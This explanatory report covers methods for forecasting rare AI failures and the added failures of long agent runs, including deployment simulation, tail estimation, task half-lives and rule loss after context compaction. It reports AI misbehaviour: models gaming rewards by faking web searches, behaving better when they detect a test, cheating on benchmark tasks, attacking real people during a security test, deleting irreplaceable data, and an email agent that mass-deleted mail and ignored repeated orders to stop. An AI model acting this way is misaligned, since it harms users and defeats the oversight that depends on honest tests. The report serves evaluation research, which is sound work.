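More recent methods can estimate the probability of rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain the model until the event becomes common. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the tests that were easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the retraining. They used models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and many of the events were simple, such as particular tokens appearing in the output.

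Another approach blends the original model with a less safe version in varying proportions, measures the failure rate in blends where failures are common, and extrapolates from them to the original. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this identified which harmful requests the model would fulfil at least once in 100,000 answers. It was as accurate as plain sampling and needed up to 30 times fewer answers.

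All these shortcuts can miss failures that the less safe version doesn't share. If the altered refund model almost always fails by accepting a missing receipt, while the original sometimes pays the wrong customer, the sample will contain many accepted missing receipts but few wrong payments, and the estimate will probably be too low. The shortcuts also require access to the model's weights or token probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't give their customers. They estimate how often a known query leads to a failure, but not how often customers will send such a query.

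### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, estimates how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues randomly sample recent conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers fix a definition and a grading procedure for each kind they want to track, and use its frequency in the simulated replies as the forecast. After release, they grade real conversations the same way to check the forecast.

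OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested pre-release forecasts on successive versions of GPT-5, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with identifying details removed. The forecasts covered 20 categories, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. The paper reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

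The main comparison was with tests that OpenAI already ran before releases, made up of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the older tests in seven (54%), hardly better than chance. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16. Difficult prompts can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but they are a poor guide to how often it will.

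Assuming that every rate would stay where it had been for the previous model, GPT-5.2, takes much less work than the simulation and predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well overall. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight. But a company can't know beforehand which rates will change, so it can't use the simulation only for those.

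Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions and scoring rules. They revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results, and later corrected two errors that had made the simulation look better than it was. The public registration and the corrections give some reason to trust the negative result.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, apparently because it earned the model undeserved credit in training. The researchers later ran an audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations that would have found the behaviour before release, but this is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times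 the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been a more accurate forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own users' conversations, which removed the effect of any change in what people wrote. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test environment and the live service. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, and have since fixed this. The result applies to upgrades of one chatbot a few months apart, and a new product could change what people ask far more.

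A company without millions of conversations can still forecast failures this way. Forecasts based on replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT data. The refund shop could replay emails that customers sent to its human staff. Those would include the angry and confusing messages its ten testers didn't think to write, though customers may write differently when they know a machine will answer.

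### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because it acts. If the shop let an unreleased agent work through last month's cases with the real payment system, the agent would pay customers twice. Stock levels and order records would also have changed since the original conversations.

Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having a separate model simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 records of runs in which OpenAI's employees had used a coding agent with GPT-5.4, and had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the final part of each. When GPT-5.5 issued a command, the simulating model wrote a plausible result. It could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier tool results, and network services that it could read but not change. A judge model then tried to tell the real version from the simulated one. The judge was wrong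 in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that the simulated results looked realistic to that judge, but weaker evidence that the tools would have returned them. The original run helps most when the new agent takes the same steps as the old one, and a new kind of failure may begin where their steps differ. In a more direct check, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 redo its own runs. Its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real records, and OpenAI describes them as just about within the margin of error.

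Sample size still limits what simulations can show. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

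### When a model recognises a test

Tests can also mislead when a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. A bigger sample doesn't correct for this, because a model that behaves well only when tested will do so however many tests are run.

Traditional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of traditional tests as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

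A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. In tests of scheming, which tempt a model to deceive its developers or sabotage their work, its reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues that reveal a test, which is one of the method's clearest advantages over handwritten tests.

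There is little published evidence on how much a model's behaviour changes when it knows it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos 5.2 links awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but gives little idea of what the model would otherwise have chosen. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with the related Claude Fable 5.2, which suggests that the effect can be large. The task offered an easy way to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very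 tentative, but a fivefold drop would be enough to make a dangerous agent look acceptable.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A team therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that a model will always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test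 as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

The refund agent could detect similar clues in its pilot, such as ten customers who all have company email addresses, or orders that never lead to a delivery. Either would be unusual in normal trade.

### What the forecasts can't reach

The methods answer different questions, so a good result from one can't replace another.

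| | Tail extrapolation | Importance sampling | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | the failure probability of the worst query among many | the failure probability of one known query | how often a misbehaviour occurs in ordinary use |
| What it needs | a failure probability for each sampled query | the model's weights or token probabilities | recent conversations and realistic tools |
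| Main assumption | the sample contains every important kind of query | the altered model fails in the same ways as the original | future users will write much like recent ones |
| Limit of published tests | about 1,000 times the sample size | one in a billion, on small models | about one in 200,000 messages |

Combining them would cover some of the gaps. A team could measure elicitation probabilities on real conversations instead of invented prompts, which would make its sample more representative. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, so that a simulation of a million conversations could reveal rarer failures. Both ideas still depend on past inputs. If fraudsters invent a new kind of forged receipt after the refund agent's release, or the shop connects the agent to a new payment service, old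 conversations provide no basis for forecasting the result.

Each method also counts only the failures that its grader detects. Several of OpenAI's categories depend on reading the model's written reasoning, because a reply that presents an invented fact as true may look the same as an honest mistake. If future models reveal less of their intentions in that reasoning, the measured failure rate could fall while the real rate stayed the same. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

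For agents, the most serious gap in these methods is in forecasting failures late in a long run. An elicitation probability describes one answer to one query, and OpenAI's chat simulations regenerate one reply. Its coding simulations can include hundreds of tool calls, but they start from a history produced by an earlier model and its user. The shop could use these methods to estimate how often its agent will misjudge a customer's opening message. To estimate what happens at step 800 of a run, it would need a history that the new agent had produced itself, including its earlier mistakes.

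## Why do long tasks fail in ways that short ones do not?

A longer run gives an agent more chances to make a mistake and gives each mistake more time to affect later steps. Suppose the refund agent gets 99.9% of its steps right, and a single wrong step ruins the run. It then completes 0.999²⁰, or 98%, of its 20-step runs, but only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, of its 1,000-step runs. The shop would see about ten failures in its 500-run pilot. After release, the agent would fail in almost two-thirds of its longest runs, even with the same accuracy per step.

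Even a pilot with no failures does not rule out frequent failures on long tasks. Its 500 runs contain 10,000 steps, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate per step. At that rate, 26% of 1,000-step runs would fail.

These figures are based on the assumptions that all steps are equally risky and that no mistake can be undone. Real agents repair some mistakes and build on others, so their long runs may go much better or much worse than calculated.

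### An agent's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, turned the compounding argument into a model of whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment if nothing has failed so far. Ord's model assumes that this rate stays constant throughout a task, whose length is the time a person would need to do it. If T₅₀ is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

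S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

T₅₀, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, because the agent has to get through two stretches of work instead of one. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The chance of success is the same whether an hour's work consists of six ten-minute parts or sixty one-minute parts.

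Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p and solving for t gives the longest task the agent can do that reliably:

T = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80% success, the longest task an agent can take on is 0.32 × T₅₀, or about a third of its half-life. For 99% success, the limit is about one seventieth of the half-life. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes, and 99.9% reliable only on tasks of up to about 50 seconds. When Ord wrote, the half-lives of the best agents were doubling every seven months. At that pace, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they first reached 50%.

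### The lengths METR has measured

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, supplied the data for Ord's model. It times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, gives an agent six runs at each task, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human task length at which the curve predicts 50% success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

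If the hazard rate were constant, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found 80% horizons that were only a quarter to a sixth of the 50% ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In February 2026, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours and about one hour, which made the 80% horizon about a fourteenth of the 50% one.

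Estimates of recent models' time horizons are very uncertain. After METR corrected a mistake in its analysis in early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these three estimates robust.

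METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and saw it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

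Everyday work may be harder for agents than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons, extrapolated from other benchmark scores, with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

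### Does the constant rate still fit?

Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which replaces t / T₅₀ in the formula with (t / T₅₀)ᵏ. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The value of k was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

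For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the two curves lead to very different expectations:

| Required success rate | Longest task at a constant rate | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

The Weibull curve predicts a lower success rate on short tasks than a constant failure rate does, and a higher one on long tasks. At 40 hours, it gives the agent a 20% chance of success instead of 6%. The 31-second estimate in the last row is unreliable. The curve METR uses fits its data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord calls such figures "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

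The failure rate across a set of tasks can fall over time even if the agent becomes no safer as it works. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 70% chance. The agent completes 64.5% of one-hour tasks and 53.5% of two-hour tasks. The overall failure rate falls from about 36% in the first hour to 17% in the second, although each task's rate is constant, because most of the hard tasks fail early and mostly easy ones remain. Real tasks of similar length can also differ widely in how hard they are for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

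Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no curve of either kind, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Comparing repeated short runs with one long run provides more information. At a constant rate, two runs at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run at a two-hour task of the same kind. The chance that both one-hour runs succeed should therefore equal the chance that the two-hour run succeeds, which is 53.5% in the example. The two-hour run should succeed more often than the pair if the rate falls during a task, and less often if it rises.

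Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. In METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer data, they did so for nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour, whereas METR's longer tasks are different tasks. A task's difficulty may grow faster than the time people need for it.

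The half-life model therefore overestimates how reliable current agents are on short tasks, and nobody has established whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a long task. To find out, researchers need to observe what agents do after a mistake.

### What happens after the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs in which agents fixed reported software bugs, operated a computer through a command line, or analysed biological data. They describe their benchmark's runs as 20 to 200 steps long, but the averages across the full collection were 28 steps for coding, 33 for computer use and 10 for science, so a typical run was not much longer than one in the refund pilot. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake if it was wrong given the evidence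 the agent had at the time and led away from any way of solving the task.

Mistakes came in clusters. In coding, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Hard tasks would produce some of this clustering even if no mistake caused another. But when an AI model traced the origin of each mistake, it attributed 42% of mistakes in the first third of a run to an earlier mistake, and 61% in the last third. For example, an agent that opens the wrong customer's order at step 5 may do everything else correctly and still refund the wrong person.

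After a first mistake, agents failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. How often they recovered depended heavily on the kind of work. Coding agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong but solved only 19% of the tasks. Their commands give less feedback on whether a repair has worked. Kwa and colleagues had already seen agents struggle with unclear feedback when they read through failed runs in 2025. Rahman and colleagues describe the contrast between coding and computer use as provisional, and the two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty.

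A difference of this size would barely show in a short pilot. Two versions of the refund agent might each make one mistake per 1,000 steps, with one recovering from 72% of its mistakes and the other from 19%. In 500 runs of 20 steps, the first would fail about three times and the second about eight, a gap that could easily be chance. In 1,000-step runs, the first would fail 24% of the time and the second 56%. The shop's failure rate would probably be closer to the second figure, because a payment system accepts a refund to the wrong customer without an error message.

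In about 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no single decisive mistake, and the run went wrong gradually.

### Finding the mistake afterwards

Long runs are also harder to check. In 84.1% of the failed coding and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so a reviewer who read only the end would have seen nothing wrong. Some runs that passed their final test had done damage along the way. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions. Three-quarters of them were irreversible, and many came late in a run when the agent was short of space.

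They also asked six AI models to read the failed runs and identify the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on coding runs, finding it 26.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did best on computer-use runs, at 32.3%. On the much shorter science runs, GPT-5.5 found it 63.2% of the time. The models often picked a step close to the mistake. When an answer within three steps counted as correct, GPT-5.5's score on coding runs rose from 21.9% to 48.7%.

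Judging whether a run contained a mistake was easier than locating it, but the models made opposite errors. On coding runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged fewer runs and missed about two-thirds of the faulty ones. A company that replaces its reviewers with a monitoring model needs to know which of these errors its monitor tends to make. Newer models may do better, but a larger model is not the only way to improve. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a four-billion-parameter model, on the human annotations, and it located mistakes better than the large models. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, success on a command-line benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This works only where the agent can make several attempts before any of them takes effect, so it can't help with refunds the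 agent has already paid.

### Failures that take weeks

Some agents, such as one that watches the news and sends a daily summary, take few steps but stay in use for weeks. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on eight such tasks. It replayed real news, market prices, company filings and social media posts from March to June 2026 on a simulated clock, so an agent could work through between two weeks and two months of events in less real time. The agent could see only what had been public at each simulated moment, and it had a spending limit.

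Jin and colleagues compared three ways of deciding when the agent acts. In the first, the agent pauses itself for as long as it chooses. In the second, it writes a small program that watches for events and wakes it. In the third, the harness wakes it on a fixed schedule, and the agent can add more times. The figures below are the average percentage of the work done correctly and on time.

| Task | Model | Agent pauses itself | Agent's own watching program | Fixed schedule |
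|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily digest of popular posts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4 | 81.7 | 95.6 |
| Daily digest of popular posts | GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recording company filings | GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.0 | 76.2 | 61.4 |
| Recording company filings | GPT-5.6 Terra | 23.3 | 70.9 | 83.1 |
| Recording company filings | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 64.0 | 74.1 | 85.2 |

In one of the digest runs, a Claude Haiku agent that controlled its own pauses worked normally for a week. It then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day, although its instructions were to deliver one a day. A one-week pilot would have made the agent look reliable. Running 100 one-week pilots side by side would not have helped, because none would have reached the second week.

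A fixed schedule prevents an agent from oversleeping, but it isn't always the best choice. When agents forecast political and economic events, those on a schedule woke most often and kept pushing their predictions towards certainty, which made many of them confidently wrong. A schedule also doesn't ensure that an agent does anything useful, as with one Qwen agent that did nothing every time it woke.

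Agents also made mistakes on the first day that they never corrected. In a task that rewarded spotting popular posts early, agents usually chose how long to pause at the start and kept to that interval all month. A Qwen agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while one that woke every six hours scored 38. Running three agents at once and keeping the one with the best record so far raised average scores on this task, for example from 23.9 to 32.1 for Qwen agents that chose their own pauses. But the researchers dropped the weaker agents on days 2 and 7, and the Claude Haiku agent's record was still good after a week.

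Among the five strongest models on each task, scores varied most between repeated runs of the same model with the same way of waking. A month without trouble from one agent is therefore weak evidence about the next month-long run, even with the same set-up. Jin and colleagues ran each combination only three to six times and left out the most expensive models, so the scores are better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they occur in the best agents.

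### How far a pilot of short tasks can be stretched

Some long runs are a series of short tasks. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a mistake in one problem doesn't affect the others. Similarly, if the refund agent spends 1,000 steps on 50 unrelated refunds, the pilot's failure rate per refund is a reasonable starting point for estimating how often it will fail. The pilot is a much weaker guide when the agent spends those steps resolving one disputed order, where each decision depends on earlier ones.

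Using short runs to predict long, dependent ones doesn't reduce the amount of testing either. Suppose the shop wants to show that no more than 1% of its 1,000-step runs fail. By the rule of three, it needs 300 long runs without a failure, or 300,000 steps. If it uses 20-step runs instead, it must show that the error rate per step is at most one in 100,000, which takes 15,000 clean runs. That is also 300,000 steps, and the result applies to long runs only if their later steps are no more likely to fail than the first 20.

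Good results on short tasks of different lengths can also give false confidence. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks hardly got harder for AI models as the time humans needed rose from two minutes to 30, but got steadily harder beyond that. A pilot that compares 3-minute tasks with 30-minute tasks might find almost no decline in success and wrongly suggest that five-hour tasks will go well.

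A short pilot can still provide better evidence about long tasks if the shop designs it to do so. Zhao suggests running the same task repeatedly at several lengths and inserting errors. For example, the shop could put a wrong order number into the agent's history at step 5 and check whether the agent corrects it by step 20. With 200 inserted errors, it could estimate the recovery rate far better than from the about ten mistakes that occur naturally in 500 runs. It could then follow some of the uncorrected errors for hundreds of steps to see how far the damage spreads.

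Other failures occur only in long runs, such as when an agent loses its instructions after the harness compacts its history. To find them, the shop has to let some runs reach full length, either in a simulation or with real customers and a person approving each payment.

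## What is lost when an agent's context fills up?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting her mail in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about it, including a screenshot in which she orders the agent three times in three minutes to stop and it carries on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

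The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to a reply from Yue quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Fortune (2026) describes that test as a pilot. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this diagnosis to her. A lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it kept going after new orders to stop. If she is right about how it started, the weeks of successful testing were no evidence against this failure, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

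### How compaction works

Compaction starts when the context reaches a size set by the harness's developers. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90% to 95% of the context window, but *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes one harness that compacts at 50% of the limit and another that compacts at 85%. The harness sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the task, and asks for a summary. It then discards the history and starts a fresh context, which typically contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses also keep the latest messages word for word. The new context often includes only as much of the user's first message as the summary repeats.

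Summaries of an agent's history grow much more slowly than the history itself. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on histories of about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. The longest history was 48 times as long as the shortest, but its summary was only three times as long, so the summary fell from 48% of the history's length to 3%. When each model summarised the same history ten times, the summaries differed in length and content, and generally differed more for longer histories. An agent can therefore keep a rule in one run and lose it in another run of the same task.

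Losing information from the context matters less if the agent can find it elsewhere. Suppose the refund agent is starting on a backlog of returns, and a manager writes, "Don't pay anything from the spring sale until I've checked it." The shop's records include the agent's payments, so after compaction it can look up which returns it has settled. But the manager's rule is a standing instruction, one that should hold for the whole task, and it exists only in the conversation, so the agent can't look it up if the summary omits it.

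*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much saved work helps. The researchers stopped coding agents three-quarters of the way through a task and removed the entire history, leaving only the changed files. The agents still finished 72% of the tasks, compared with 16% when they had to start from the original files with the same number of actions left. Web searches leave no such files. Search agents completed 53% of tasks when their history was compacted a quarter of the way through, but only 35% when it was compacted three-quarters of the way through. In coding, the success rate rose from 64% to 86% when compaction came later.

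Salle and colleagues suspect that models fill summaries with whatever they need to continue the task, and an agent can continue without remembering a rule. Training may encourage this. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the usual reward for completing a task covers the whole run and gives only indirect feedback on each summary. If the reward doesn't depend on following a rule, a summary that omits the rule can earn as much as one that keeps it.

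### A missing rule and an overlooked one

Models can also overlook a rule that is still in the context. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced ConPACT, a set of tests that separately measure whether users' rules survive compaction and whether models then follow them. In one test, they gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a set of tools and a history of about 100,000 tokens. They then made a request meant to make it break one of six rules, such as to draft emails but never send them.

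| What the context contained | Responses that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history, with no rule | 27.8% |
| Summary of a history that included the rule | 31.8% |
| Full history, with the rule in the first message | 73.4% |
| Summary, with the rule repeated after it | 99.7% |

The model followed the rule almost every time when the rule was at the end of the context, but broke it in about a quarter of cases when the rule was 100,000 tokens back. After compaction, the model did little better than it would have without the rule. These figures exclude responses too unclear to judge.

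Weaker models may make so little use of a rule far back in their context that losing it changes little. In a version of the test with two possible answers, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, chose the right one 45.7% of the time with the rule far back in the full history and 44.5% of the time with no rule. Larger models have the problem too. In a July 2026 passage quoted by generichousewife b on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI wrote that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (runs), and that training them for this helped. The quoted passage doesn't distinguish between runs with and without compaction.

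### What agents do after the rule disappears

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that compaction leads to broken rules. Each simulated session began with a company rule, continued with routine work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. For example, a rule might forbid emailing anyone outside the company, and the final request would be to email a contract to an outside lawyer. Software checked whether the agent's last action broke the rule. In the main experiment, Chen tested nine rules on seven models, three times each under each of seven conditions, for 189 sessions per condition and 1,323 in all.

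While the rule was in context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen never gave the agents the rule, they did what it forbade in 47% of sessions, so compaction undid almost two-thirds of the rule's effect.

The violation rate was 0% in sessions where the summary kept the rule and 38% where the summary dropped it. Those figures include sessions in which Chen had planted text to push the rule out, but a smaller check of 81 compacted sessions, with three AI judges voting on whether the rule had survived, gave nearly the same result, 0% and 40%. A further test on GLM-5.1 gives clearer evidence that the omission caused the violations. The agent broke the rule in 60% of sessions when its summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary.

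Compaction increased violations of company-specific rules far more than violations of general safety norms. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for five local rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English, but by only six points for four general norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn to refuse such disclosures in training, so they don't need a reminder, but training can't teach them a particular company's spending limit. A pilot that tests only for obviously dangerous actions could therefore find nothing wrong with an agent that loses most of the company's rules.

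Where a rule appears matters as much. Chen gave three models the same local rules through different channels. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from a user's message, 45 when it came from the agent's stored memory, and 33 when it came from a tool's output. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, because the harness did not compact that message.

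How often an agent breaks the rule also depends heavily on which model writes the summary. When GLM-5.1 wrote it, agents built on three different models broke the rule in 7% to 13% of sessions. When DeepSeek or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it, they did so in 33% to 93%. Each pairing of agent and summary-writing model had only 15 sessions, but GLM-5.1 itself broke the rule in 53% of sessions when it worked from a DeepSeek summary. A company that moves summarising to a cheaper model can make its agent more likely to break rules without changing the agent's own model.

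The 30% figure depends on the tight word limit Chen set for the summaries. In a separate test, raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of summaries that kept the rule from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. But the main test compacted each history only once. Over four rounds of compaction, violations rose to 78%.

Wang and colleagues tested a situation closer to Yue's. They filled an inbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and told a gpt-oss-120b agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The harness compacted the history when it reached 100,000 tokens, using the same summarising instructions as OpenClaw. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going, without approving any deletion.

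Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (about 37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The 100 sessions branched from only 20 compacted histories, each continued five times, so they contain less independent evidence than 100 separate histories would. The experiment shows that the failure Yue described can happen, but it can't confirm that it happened to her.

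### Why task scores can hide the loss

Compaction often damages agents' work less than it damages their rules, so a pilot can miss the problem even when its runs are long enough to trigger compaction. Salle and colleagues tested agents on three sets of long tasks: reproducing published AI research, rebuilding a program without its source code, and training a small language model. They varied the context length that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at 160,000 tokens and about two at 380,000, yet its scores barely changed. Neither did those of Claude Opus 4.6, the other model they tested closely with a million-token window. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did worse on the research task when compaction came early, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60.

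The agents' summaries lost rules even though the harness had instructed the model to keep constraints that should persist. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating: the agent could not copy the reference program, could not use the internet, and had to write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. A person who checked 110 summaries mostly agreed with the AI judge that had counted the rules, and most of the judge's errors understated the loss.

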